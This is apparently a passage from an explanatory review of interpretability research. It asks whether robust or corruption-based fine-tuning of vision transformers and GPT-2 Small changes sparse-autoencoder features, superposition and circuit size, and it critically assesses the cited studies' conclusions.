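Robustness can also improve with almost no visible change in the autoencoder's features. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six versions of ViT-B/16, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, on corrupted photographs. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although they did not search for the worst perturbation. For each version, they used 10,000 images with one corruption at one strength, either Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, or Gaussian noise, which adds it.

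Blur training worked well on new blurred images, and stronger blur in training worked better.

| Network | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.9% | 86.0% |
| Fine-tuned on blur, level 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| Fine-tuned on blur, level 2 | 74.4% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on blur, level 4 | 75.3% | 92.9% |

Fine-tuning on noise likewise helped with new noisy images. But training on either blur or noise barely helped with the other, and accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. The experiment shows that a network can become substantially better at handling one corruption without becoming more robust in general. It used only one corruption of each kind, so it doesn't establish that robustness never transfers between coarse and fine changes.

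Gao and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's second-to-last transformer layer. For each image patch, they compared the autoencoder's features before and after blurring. If fine-tuning had made this layer less sensitive to blur, the two sets of features should have become more similar. But the distribution of similarities was nearly the same in the original network and the one fine-tuned on the strongest blur.

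Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain in robustness may not depend on fundamental changes in the learned representations. Their measurement supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares clean and blurred images within each network, not the features of one network with those of the other. Two networks could have different features that change by the same amount under blur. Fine-tuning did, however, make the correct class the leading prediction at an earlier layer and change the attention to different parts of blurred images. The improvement could also come from small changes in the directions that matter most for the class, which would barely affect an average over all features.

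### Fewer features and easier explanations

"Untangled" can mean that each unit responds to only one feature, or that the features' directions don't overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a unit can respond to several features even when their directions don't overlap. If fur points along (0.71, 0.71) and wheels along (0.71, −0.71), both features activate the first unit, but their directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Rotating them would give each feature its own unit without changing the amount of superposition. Robust training could therefore produce either kind of untangling without the other.

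The experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues gave little sign that robust training makes the units themselves clearer. Autoencoder features might still be easier to interpret than units, but a low reconstruction error doesn't establish this. Shi and colleagues cite experiments with sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Shi and colleagues also warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's output.

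Fewer features don't guarantee a simpler computation either. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found that a robust version of the language model GPT-2 Small used 26% fewer features on one task. However, the part of the network needed to reproduce its behaviour was smaller only when the reproduction had to be at least 90% faithful.

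For vision models, there is stronger evidence that robust training makes a network represent fewer features than that it makes the network easier to understand. The toy models drop some features entirely, and the ten-class networks usually have fewer effective features. Fewer features are easier to inspect, but the network may lose information it needs. Robust classifiers are less accurate on clean photographs, which is consistent with such a loss but doesn't prove that dropped features are the cause.

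The recognisable reconstructions by Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the features left after robust training can still be closer to what people see. Robust training may replace some fragile patterns with more visible ones, which could make a network easier to understand even when its number of effective features rises.

A direct test would compare standard and robust networks of the same design and similar accuracy. Researchers would estimate features for both, show people examples of each feature, and ask them to predict how removing it would change the network's classification of a new photograph. If people predicted better for the robust network even when they saw the same number of features from each, the advantage couldn't come only from having fewer features to inspect.
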